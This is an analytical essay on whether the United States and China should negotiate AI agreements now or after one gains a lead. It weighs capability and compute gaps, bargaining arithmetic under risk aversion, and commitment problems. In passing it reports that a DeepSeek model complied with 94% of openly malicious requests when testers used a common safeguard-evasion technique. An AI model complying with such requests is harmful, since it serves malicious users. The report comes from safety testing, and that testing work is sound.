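# Bargaining over AI now or after gaining a lead

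## What are the two sequences, and how balanced is AI power today?

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military power. Much of the worry about their rivalry concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, which nobody has built yet. A state that built it well before its rival might become too strong for the rival to resist its demands, and a state that rushed might lose control of what it built. Both therefore have reasons to want an agreement to limit development, set up a shared project or divide the gains. In the "bargaining now" sequence, they negotiate while power is roughly balanced and nobody knows who will win. In the "lead first" sequence, one of them secures a clear advantage in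 AI before negotiating and uses it to shape the terms.

The same two states could bargain before or after one of them gains a lead. Suppose that in 2027 American and Chinese models are a few months apart, and neither government can tell whose laboratories will be first to hand most of their research over to AI. The two governments agree to cap the largest training runs, inspect each other's big data centres, and fix each side's share of any wealth the technology eventually brings. By 2029 it is clear that the American laboratories would have won an open race. The agreement now requires Washington to give up an advantage, and a president who never signed it must decide whether to honour it.

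In the second sequence, the United States and China hold no talks in 2027. The United States tightens its controls on chip exports, stops Chinese firms from copying American models and concentrates on speed. By 2029 its best systems are eighteen months ahead, and it then invites China to negotiate for the first time. It offers access to American AI in return for limits that bind China more tightly than the United States. China may sign because its alternatives are poor, but it has also had two years to race harder, steal what it could not build and prepare for the American lead to become dangerous.

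Both sequences have serious advocates. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by the research group Forethought, sketches a deal that the two powers could make now to share future resources, while both are unsure who would otherwise dominate. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a person can.) *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months and expects safety talks with China to go best from that position.

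### The terms of the argument

A lead is how far ahead one side's best AI systems are, usually measured in months. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress that could follow once AI does most AI research, because each generation of systems would then help to build the next. A three-month lead could matter much more during such a period than at the ordinary pace, because laboratories might make several years' worth of progress in that time.

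A decisive strategic advantage is a position so strong that its holder could dominate all rivals. Whether AI can confer one is disputed. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, Graylin doubts that it can, arguing that AI development has no finish line and that competitors can replicate what the leader builds. Graylin points out that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years.

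In a worked example from Forethought, two states each control 10 units of resources today. Whichever gains a decisive strategic advantage ends up with 10,000, and the other drops to 1. Each thinks it has a 50% chance of winning. Both value every tenfold increase in resources equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. This is a simple way to model risk aversion, the preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average payoff. On these assumptions, racing for the advantage is worth the same to each state as a guaranteed √(10,000 × 1) = 100 units, although its average payoff is about 5,000.

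The 100 units each state expects without a deal are its reservation value, the worst deal it would accept. The bargaining range is the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. With 10,000 units to divide, the range includes every split that gives each side more than 100. An even split gives each side 5,000, fifty times its reservation value.

A range that wide still does not guarantee an agreement. In the imagined 2029, the United States has honoured a treaty up to the point of winning and could then take nearly everything by breaking it. Chinese negotiators can foresee this in 2027, so they face a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a party that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep it. Verification, or checking that the other parties keep to an agreement, addresses the separate problem of hidden cheating. The SALT and START treaties on American and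 Soviet nuclear arsenals relied on satellites and on-site inspections for this. Verification does not solve the commitment problem, because inspectors who report a breach cannot make a much stronger state stop.

### The gap between the best models

The newest estimate of the American lead in models is about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the best publicly available proprietary models. On 3 December the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337 on an index that puts models of different dates on a common scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

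Other published estimates of the gap range from about six weeks to eleven months. Much of that spread comes from the method, as the estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K3 show. Moonshot announced the model, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) placed it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. Raschka puts it 95 days behind, counting from the day Moonshot released the weights.

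The two indexes weight tests differently. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis score, and Kimi K3 is good at those. Epoch's index estimates each test's difficulty as well as each model's ability, so passing a hard test is stronger evidence of ability than passing an easy one. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 still scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

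The gap is wider still in hacking. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3 in July (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026), the model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

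The figures above measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is today. A negotiator may care more about the forward gap, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present position. In July scaling01 projected that Chinese laboratories would need 8.6 to 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected partners in April. That forecast now looks a little long. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview was about as capable as the later Claude Fable 5, and Raschka's figures imply that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Fable 5 when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, about seven months after partners received Mythos Preview. The two analyses use different indexes, so this is a rough check on it.

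The measured gap also depends on the date, because it grows by a day each day until the follower releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because 29 days had passed. Averages are therefore steadier. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of fourteen, and that every model at the frontier has been American. Two measures of the gap between open-weight and closed models suggest a shorter lag this year. Epoch AI puts it at four months on average since January, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task a model can complete. Neither compares countries directly, but Chinese laboratories make most of the leading open-weight models.

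All of these comparisons miss models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it, so public release dates probably understate the American lead. However, Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models proprietary, so comparisons of open-weight models may overstate the lead.

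Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look almost trivial. Caixin Global (2026) took a figure of 2.7% from Stanford's annual AI Index and described it in a headline as near parity. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3% in October and calls that the lowest on record, so the two figures presumably rest on different measures. Stanford HAI (2026), the institute behind the AI Index, lists scores from Arena, where people vote between the answers of two models. In March Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and Alibaba's had 1,449, so voters would choose the American model in about 58% of direct contests. Score gaps like these do not show how many months the Chinese models need to catch up.

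Who runs a test can also affect the result. In May, an American government evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's model prompted a forum thread titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. One commenter suspected DeepSeek of tuning its model to public tests, but allowed for a less charitable explanation, that American models win on tests only the American government can run.

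The American lead in public models was roughly three to six months in December 2026. It was about three months in everyday coding and office work, about six on broad measures of ability, and probably longer in hacking.

### The gap in compute

The two sides are far from equal in compute. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study from Epoch AI, examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of China's largest AI data centres. The researchers used satellite photographs of the cooling units to work out how much power the buildings can handle, and Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips are inside. They estimate that the campus has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in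 Tennessee, and even the top of the interval would be only about 12%. They also found two other Chinese sites that probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

A country could in principle make up for small sites by having many of them, but China's total compute is also far smaller than that of the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. New production will not close the gap soon. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia this year, and without foreign memory chips that figure could drop to around 1% by 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, however,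 Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives Nvidia about 100 times as much compute as Huawei, which is where the 1% comes from.

These figures leave out some of the chips Chinese laboratories can use. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese firms also rent chips abroad, which a count by location assigns to other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report of a *South China Morning Post* story, puts this rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents this year, roughly twelve times Horinger's capacity, and at 2.8 million by the end of 2027. American policy could move the balance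 further. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

### Close in models, far apart in chips

A country with about a seventh of its rival's compute can stay only a few months behind in models partly because following is easier than leading. Followers can see which directions have worked at the frontier, and they can train models on the outputs of stronger ones, which is called distillation. Anthropic attributes China's position to its talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation. Graylin thinks this underrates Chinese research, since about half of the world's AI researchers come from China and American laboratories also distil from one another.

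A test score measures how well one copy of the best model performs, while compute determines how many copies a country can run, how fast they work and how many experiments its laboratories can try. If two states had equally good models but one had seven times as many chips, that state would have far more artificial workers. Anthropic's argument for a durable American lead depends on this advantage, which would matter most in an intelligence explosion, when the artificial workers would be doing the research.

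The record so far only partly supports that argument. The United States has had most of the compute for years, yet by Graylin's account its lead in models shrank from 12 to 14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening export controls. Defenders of the controls can reply that smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation kept China close. That explanation can now be tested, because Washington and the American laboratories moved in November to block all three at once, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Parekh forecasts that the American lead will grow to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecasts nine months at most. Raschka's 93-day figure came too soon after the measures to confirm or refute either forecast.

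### What "now" means

The United States already leads China by a wide margin in chips and by a few months in models. It is therefore too late for the two countries to bargain before either has a lead, which is one thing people can mean when they urge governments to bargain now.

Bargaining now can also mean bargaining before the leader can use its lead. A state with clearly better models may still need time to turn them into power over others. Graylin notes that the American military can take more than a year to certify a model, and cites reports that planners of this year's operations in Iran used a 20-month-old model. Anthropic, by contrast, expects a government to field a new military capability in weeks.

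Forethought's proposal rests on a different condition, that nobody yet knows who will end up with a decisive advantage. A modest lead does not remove this uncertainty, because a government three months ahead can still doubt that it will win. The uncertainty fades gradually as one side's chances of winning approach 100%. From here on, "bargaining now" means bargaining before anyone knows who will win.

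December 2026 still qualifies, but the odds are probably not 50-50. If the American government interpreted the compute figures as Anthropic does, it would put its own chances well above the 50% in Forethought's example. That would raise its reservation value and give it reason to hold out for more than half.

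## Why would not knowing the winner make an early bargain worth more?

An insurance policy helps a homeowner and an insurer only if they sign it before lightning strikes the house. Forethought applies the same logic to a race for superintelligence. While both governments could still lose, each can get protection against losing by agreeing to give up part of what it would gain by winning. Once one of them has won, it no longer needs that protection and has no reason to give anything up.

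*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that states value a guarantee of 20% of all power and resources after superintelligence more than a 20% chance of controlling everything. The United States and China could therefore promise each other now, before either knows who will win, that the winner would respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both options give a state 20% on average, so the argument depends entirely on how much a state fears ending up with nothing.

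### The arithmetic

In the previous section's example, where the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1, each state's reservation value at even odds was 100 units. Together, the two states need 200 units to prefer a deal, which leaves 9,800 of the 10,000 to share. Forethought calls this remainder the surplus.

Each side's reservation value depends on its odds of winning. If both sides value every tenfold increase in resources equally, they value resources by their base-10 logarithm, so the loser's 1 unit is worth 0 and the winner's 10,000 units are worth 4. If the stronger side has a probability p of winning, it expects a value of 4p from racing, so its reservation value is 10 to the power 4p. The weaker side's is 10 to the power 4(1 − p). At 80% odds, the stronger side would need at least about 1,585 units to accept a deal, and the weaker side would need about 6.

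| Stronger side's chance of winning | Its reservation value | Weaker side's reservation value | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The surplus shrinks slowly and then quickly as one side becomes more likely to win. The stronger side's reservation value rises tenfold with every 25 percentage points added to its chance of winning, while the weaker side's can fall by only 99 units in total. Moving from even odds to an 80% chance therefore reduces the surplus by only 14%, and moving from 80% to 99% removes most of the rest.

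An even split gives each side 5,000 units, which have a logarithmic value of about 3.7. The stronger side expects a value of 4p from racing, where p is its chance of winning, so it prefers to race once p passes roughly 0.92. An even split therefore suits both countries only when the American odds of winning are between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, a deal is still possible, but it has to favour the stronger side. At 95% odds the leader would insist on at least 63% of the total, and at 99% on at least 91%.

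Forethought argues that both sides can do better by signing a bargain now, even when the leader expects better terms if it waits. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning, and within a year its odds will move to either 95% or 65%, with equal probability. (They have to average 80%, because governments that expected a rise would already have raised their estimate.) If the two states always divide the surplus equally, the leader would get about 5,790 units today, but by waiting it would get either 8,150 or 5,190, an average of 6,670, so it would rather wait. The follower can change its mind by offering 6,670 now, which gives the leader the average result of waiting without the risk. The follower gains too, because it keeps a certain 3,330 instead of a gamble between 1,850 and 4,810 with the same average.

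Forethought draws the same conclusion from the size of the surplus, which in this example would fall from 8,409 today to an average of about 6,630 next year. If the two states are sure to sign eventually, they would lose less than this difference by waiting, because a later deal would still divide all 10,000 units. The loss from waiting is much larger if they might never sign.

### How much depends on the fear of losing

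The surplus in this example comes mostly from assuming that governments have logarithmic values. If their values are linear instead, so that every extra unit is worth as much as the last, a 50% chance of 10,000 units is worth 5,000, and each side demands half. At 80% odds, the leader demands 8,000 and the follower 2,000. The two demands add up to the whole total at any odds, so there is no surplus.

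Such governments would gain from a deal only by avoiding the losses a race would cause. If racing wasted 1,000 units on military preparations and sabotage, a deal would give them 1,000 units to share. Losing control of the technology could destroy far more. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to study when two rival states would pause development. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. If catastrophe left both sides with nothing, that risk would lower each side's reservation value under linear values from 5,000 to 4,250. A deal that removed the danger would then create a surplus of 1,500. That is a reason to bargain, but the surplus is less than a sixth of what logarithmic values produce.

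Most plausible attitudes lie between or beyond these two cases. Economists describe them with an index of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for linear values and 1 for logarithmic ones. Someone with an index of 1 would be indifferent to a coin toss that either doubled or halved their wealth, and someone with a higher index would refuse it. The table shows the same race for four values of the index. Its last column assumes that each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning.

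| Index of relative risk aversion | Reservation value at even odds | Surplus at even odds | Highest odds at which the leader accepts an even split | Surplus if each side expects a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 5,000 | 0 | 50% | None: demands exceed the total by 4,000 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 2,550 | 4,900 | 70% | 116 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 100 | 9,800 | 92% | 8,738 |
| 1.4 | 5 | 9,989 | 99% | 9,965 |

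Both sides could easily be optimistic about winning. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so rivals can disagree about who is stronger even when they see the same evidence. They quote President Trump as saying, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." Suppose Beijing is just as confident, and each side puts its chance of winning at 70%. With linear values, each demands 7,000 of the 10,000 units, so no deal is possible. With logarithmic values, each demands only 631, and both could accept an even split even if they put their chances at 92%.

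The example also assumes that the loser is nearly ruined. If a race left the winner with 9,000 units and the loser with 1,000, each side's reservation value at even odds would rise to 3,000. An even split would then be worth only two-thirds more than racing, compared with fifty times as much in the original example. Graylin, who doubts that AI can give any state lasting dominance, would presumably expect an outcome closer to this one. A smaller prize for winning makes a bargain less valuable, but in the game studied by Roussel and colleagues it also makes a mutual pause easier to sustain, since a state that pauses loses less if its rival cheats.

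### Do governments weigh power this way?

MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people usually have an index of relative risk aversion above 1, and that American federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis use 1.4. Those figures would make the case for an early bargain even stronger than in the logarithmic example. But these figures describe how people value income, which is weak evidence about how a president or party leadership would value dominance over a rival.

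The political scientist Barry O'Neill doubts that the question makes sense in its usual form. Economists call a person risk-neutral if they are indifferent between a gamble and getting its average payoff for certain. That definition needs a goal measured in equal steps, such as dollars, because otherwise nobody can work out the average. In *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, O'Neill (1998) argues that decisions about treaties, alliances and wars usually involve a bundle of goals with no such scale.

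Even where a scale exists, the choice of scale can decide whether someone counts as risk-averse. O'Neill imagines someone who invests $10,000 for ten years at an uncertain interest rate. The same decision counts as risk-seeking if we measure the outcome by the interest rate and risk-averse if we measure it in dollars. Similarly, the states in the logarithmic example are risk-averse over units of resources, but they would be risk-neutral if the example counted tenfold steps instead. Nobody knows what a unit of resources would be after superintelligence, so nobody can say which description is right.

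The argument for an early bargain can survive this objection if we describe a government by what it would choose, not by a label such as "cautious". We can ask how likely a government would have to be to win everything before it turned down a guaranteed half. The answer is 50% for a government with linear values and about 92% for one with logarithmic values. This question makes sense whatever the units are, but the past offers little help in answering it. Scholars have described Britain and France as risk-takers for intervening at Suez in 1956, and President Eisenhower as cautious for staying out. But O'Neill points out that a cautious leader will also choose the uncertain course if its prospects are good enough, so the choice alone does not reveal the leader's attitude to risk.

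The starting point may matter too. According to prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose. O'Neill shows that R. D. Luce's theory of choice leads to the same pattern without needing a measurable scale. An American government that regards its primacy as normal might see an even split as a loss and prefer to gamble, while a Chinese government used to trailing might see the same split as a gain. On this view, Washington would be harder to persuade, even if it believed the odds were level.

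### Why a close race tempts both sides to run

Goldstein and Salib (2025) made a similar argument from risk aversion in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, a year before Forethought's paper. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts at mile 9.5 against an opponent at mile 0 should probably run. If both runners are at the starting line and can agree to cancel the race, they should. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is.

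The footrace analogy may be weak in one respect, because the prize in a footrace is the same whether the winner is an inch or a mile ahead, but an AI lead may be worth more the larger it gets. An AI that is 5% better than its rival might bring an extra 5% of world output, and one that is 10% better might bring 20%. If so, a state that is already ahead gains more from each further step, while two states that are level gain very little from trying harder. That strengthens the case for a truce between equals and weakens it for a country that already has a head start. In the footrace analogy, the United States, with about seven times China's compute, is somewhere between the starting line and mile 9.5.

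In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state either pauses to make its AI as safe as possible or races with ordinary precautions. When the two are nearly level and neither fears catastrophe enough to pause, both race, even if they can see that it will probably end badly. Cutting a few corners on safety is most likely to change who wins when the gap is small.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Goldstein and Salib look at what the states would choose together, whereas Roussel and colleagues look at what each state would do if the other might cheat. A close race makes an agreement more valuable but also makes cheating on it more tempting.

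Uncertainty helps more than closeness in this model. When Roussel and colleagues increase the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and about how much capability it would take, pausing becomes rational under a wider range of conditions, because neither state can count on a sprint to succeed. So a three-month gap could be dangerous if both governments knew exactly what superintelligence required, and much less dangerous if neither did.

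Even a bargain both sides wanted would face the commitment problem. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, which summarizes the paper, objected that powerful parties have often broken such deals. The paper's suggestions include balanced growth and AI systems that both sides build to enforce the terms.

### Signing before anyone understands the stakes

Political philosophers and economists have long used ignorance to explain how people might agree on fair rules. John Harsanyi in 1955, and John Rawls in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asked what arrangements people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. Harsanyi concluded that they would maximise a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, and Rawls that they would protect whoever ended up worst off. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent*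 (1962) describes a situation closer to that of two states. People choosing a constitution know who they are but cannot predict which side of later votes they will be on, so they have reason to accept rules that treat both sides tolerably. Forethought grants that the United States and China have only a partial veil, but still expects deals made under more uncertainty to reflect mutual benefit more and bargaining power less than deals made later.

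Rawls's imaginary negotiators know a good deal about how societies work, but real negotiators in 2027 would know neither their own prospects nor what they were dividing, which might include new weapons, billions of artificial workers or the energy of other stars. The main objection to early deals is that governments would make very large and nearly irreversible commitments before they were wise enough to make them well.

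Regret alone does not show that a deal was a mistake, since someone whose house never burns down may wish they had saved the premium even though buying insurance was reasonable. The objection concerns parties who later realise that they misunderstood what they were giving up. Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

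One way to limit such mistakes is to cap what anyone can commit. Forethought suggests a limit of perhaps 10% of each individual's eventual claim on future resources. Between states, a cap that low would still keep most of the bargain's benefit under logarithmic values. Suppose both states promise only that the winner will give the loser a tenth of the 10,000 units. At even odds, the promise raises the value of each side's prospects from 100 units to 3,000, compared with 5,000 for an even split. A promise of 1% would raise it to about 1,000, because the loser's first few units matter most and the winner loses very little by giving them up. A leader with a 95% chance of winning would reject an even split but would still gain by exchanging promises of a tenth. Under linear values, the bargain would have no benefit to preserve.

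Voiding clauses would protect the parties in a different way. Courts already release people from contracts that they signed under duress or by mistake, or whose terms are outrageously one-sided. Forethought would also let the parties agree that a future AI model could cancel a deal if it judged that they had reasoned badly given what they could have known. This suits private contracts better than treaties, because a state that had won the race would have a strong incentive to claim that it had misunderstood the deal when it merely regretted it. It could then use the clause to escape just when the loser needed the deal's protection.

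States could also limit the agreement to certain resources or give it an expiry date. Forethought describes a staged version in which the first deal would cover only resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years, and the parties would promise to negotiate the rest near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible.

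Forethought acknowledges that staging has a serious weakness. If one party has become much stronger by the time talks resume, the new terms will reflect its strength. In the worked example, a state whose odds had risen to 99% could hold out for at least 91% of whatever the first deal had left open. An approaching deadline would also give both sides a reason to race for a better bargaining position, and the original deal might collapse before it expired. A 20-year stage looks especially risky if an intelligence explosion could settle who wins within a few years, because most of the resources would then be negotiated after the winner was known.

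Judging by the figures for the 10% cap, two states could avoid part of this problem by making a small guarantee permanent and leaving everything else to later talks. If governments value resources roughly logarithmically, the small guarantee would provide most of the insurance, and neither side would have to decide what happens to the remaining 90% before understanding its value.

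## What is the case for gaining a lead first?

An early bargain would protect the United States if it lost the race. People who want a lead first would rather make losing less likely and then negotiate with a China that has fewer alternatives. They also expect a lead to be useful even without an agreement.

Three writers set out versions of this strategy in 2024. In June, *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, called for a lead of about two years, after which Washington would offer China a deal once an American victory was clear. In July, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", under which the United States and its allies would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries and use export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting them. In October, *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive,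 Dario Amodei, described an "entente" of democracies that would gain military superiority through AI and share the benefits with its supporters, until its adversaries were better off accepting the same offer than competing. All three drew on the nuclear-age policy under which the United States helped countries with civilian nuclear power if they agreed not to build weapons.

Parts of these texts are now out of date. Aschenbrenner thought there was a good chance that China could mass-produce AI chips within a few years, and feared that it would match American models by stealing the methods behind them. China is still very short of chips, yet its models are only months behind American ones.

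Amodei has also changed position and now wants both a slowdown and a lead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, Amodei again called for a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. In the same essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

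The case for gaining a lead first is that a lead would leave China worse off without a deal, give the leader time for safety work, let it choose the rules, and protect it from a rival that would cheat or refuse to sign. Each of these four claims could be true while the others are false.

### A worse alternative for China

Anthropic calls a lead a prerequisite for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states. It expects a commanding advantage to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. The reasoning is that a country will accept less in a deal when it would fare worse without one.

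The example from the previous section shows how a lead might improve the leader's terms. With logarithmic values, moving from even odds to a 95% American chance of winning raises the American reservation value steeply, while China's was already so low that it can hardly fall. If the two countries split the surplus equally, China's share drops from 5,000 units to about 1,850. The United States gets better terms mainly because it would now do better without a deal, and only slightly because China would do worse. But doing better without a deal also gives the United States less reason to make one.

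A lead gives Washington leverage only if Chinese leaders believe it will last and Washington can give or withhold something that China cannot get elsewhere. Advocates mostly point to chips. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told the Senate that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that manufacturers made roughly a hundred times as many of them. Chhabra, who is Anthropic's head of national security, described the machines that make advanced chips as a decisive source of strategic leverage. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chip supplies "huge, really huge".

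However, Beijing has been reluctant to buy the chips Washington was willing to sell. After the United States allowed Nvidia to export its H200 chips, the Chinese government made companies seek approval before buying them. Graylin cites remarks by the American commerce secretary suggesting that sales were still zero this spring. Graylin also argues that export controls push China to build its own supply chain, which is one or two generations behind the best Western one. As the two supply chains separate, Washington will have less to offer or withhold in later talks.

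Beijing may want better chips than the H200, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line, which by late 2025 the Trump administration had ruled out selling. Amodei gave a broader reply in an early 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, saying that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years but that the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. If so, Washington loses little by using up its leverage now. If AI takes longer to change the balance of power, the controls would trade a lasting source of influence for a short advantage.

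### Time for safety work

Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its systems safe. Aschenbrenner called this "cashing in" part of the lead. The leader might delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or give much of its compute to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Aschenbrenner thought a two-month lead would leave no margin.

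A six-month pause would use up all of the present American lead of roughly three to six months. It would use half of a 12-month lead and a quarter of a 24-month lead, if Chinese laboratories kept to their previous pace. They might go faster, because they could keep distilling the American models already on the market.

Anthropic argues that companies in a close race will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and that governments will hesitate to regulate. It adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. In an American government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are evidence that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions, but not that American laboratories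 would take more if they were further ahead.

That second step has some theoretical support from the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a narrow gap tempts both sides to cut corners. The political scientist Jeff Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would be safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a critique of Anthropic's paper, he cites a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which extra teams make a race more dangerous at low levels of capability and less dangerous at high ones. That result concerns the number of competitors, so it is of little help in judging how far ahead the leader should be.

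A bigger difficulty is that American laboratories also race each other. A two-year lead over China gives Anthropic no time to spare if OpenAI is a month behind. Amodei answered in 2025 that one law can bind all the Western companies, but nothing comparable can bind both the United States and China. On this view, a lead provides extra time only if Congress makes the companies use it. Amodei's June essay proposed compulsory outside testing of powerful models and a government power to block unsafe ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation.

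A lead might make such laws easier to pass. Opponents say that China would jump ahead if American companies slowed down, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that they were right. But American models have been ahead of Chinese ones for years, and Amodei still concluded this September that their capabilities were improving too fast for safety work to keep up. The companies have not voluntarily used their existing lead to slow down.

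### Power over the rules

Anthropic thinks the political systems that produce the most advanced AI will shape the norms for using it. Amodei's June essay describes how a coalition might shape those norms. Members would share chips, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another and align how they approve new medicines. The coalition would start with democracies and try to keep making membership more attractive and exclusion more of a disadvantage. Ideally, Amodei writes, the whole world would eventually join.

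This assumes that countries will adopt the rules of whoever builds the best models, an assumption Anthropic only partly shares. In its paper, Anthropic says that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and selling it more cheaply abroad. Graylin thinks this is already happening. In April, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. Users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times. Anthropic replies that businesses still adopt Chinese open-weight models less than closed ones.

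Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. Ding concludes that China is poor at spreading new technology through its economy, and so would not win the contest over adoption just by having good models. Graylin and Ding disagree about China's strengths, but both think the gap between the best models matters less than Anthropic believes.

Influence over third countries also differs from influence over China. A country with no advanced AI of its own might accept American safety rules in return for access, much as countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections in return for civilian technology. The Soviet Union already had a large nuclear arsenal and kept it when it joined the nonproliferation treaty. China has its own models, so its position is closer to the Soviet Union's.

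### Protection against cheating or refusal

Aschenbrenner called the hope of an international treaty on AI safety "fanciful". The arms agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by secretly building more. But if a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a state could gain such an advantage through breakout, which means secretly or suddenly resuming the work an agreement forbade.

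A lead would give the United States more time to react if China broke an agreement. Suppose China hid a forbidden project for six months before inspectors found it. The United States might still have time to respond if it had been 18 months ahead, but might not if it had been only three months ahead. The benefit depends on how fast the secret project moved and how quickly the United States could restart its own work.

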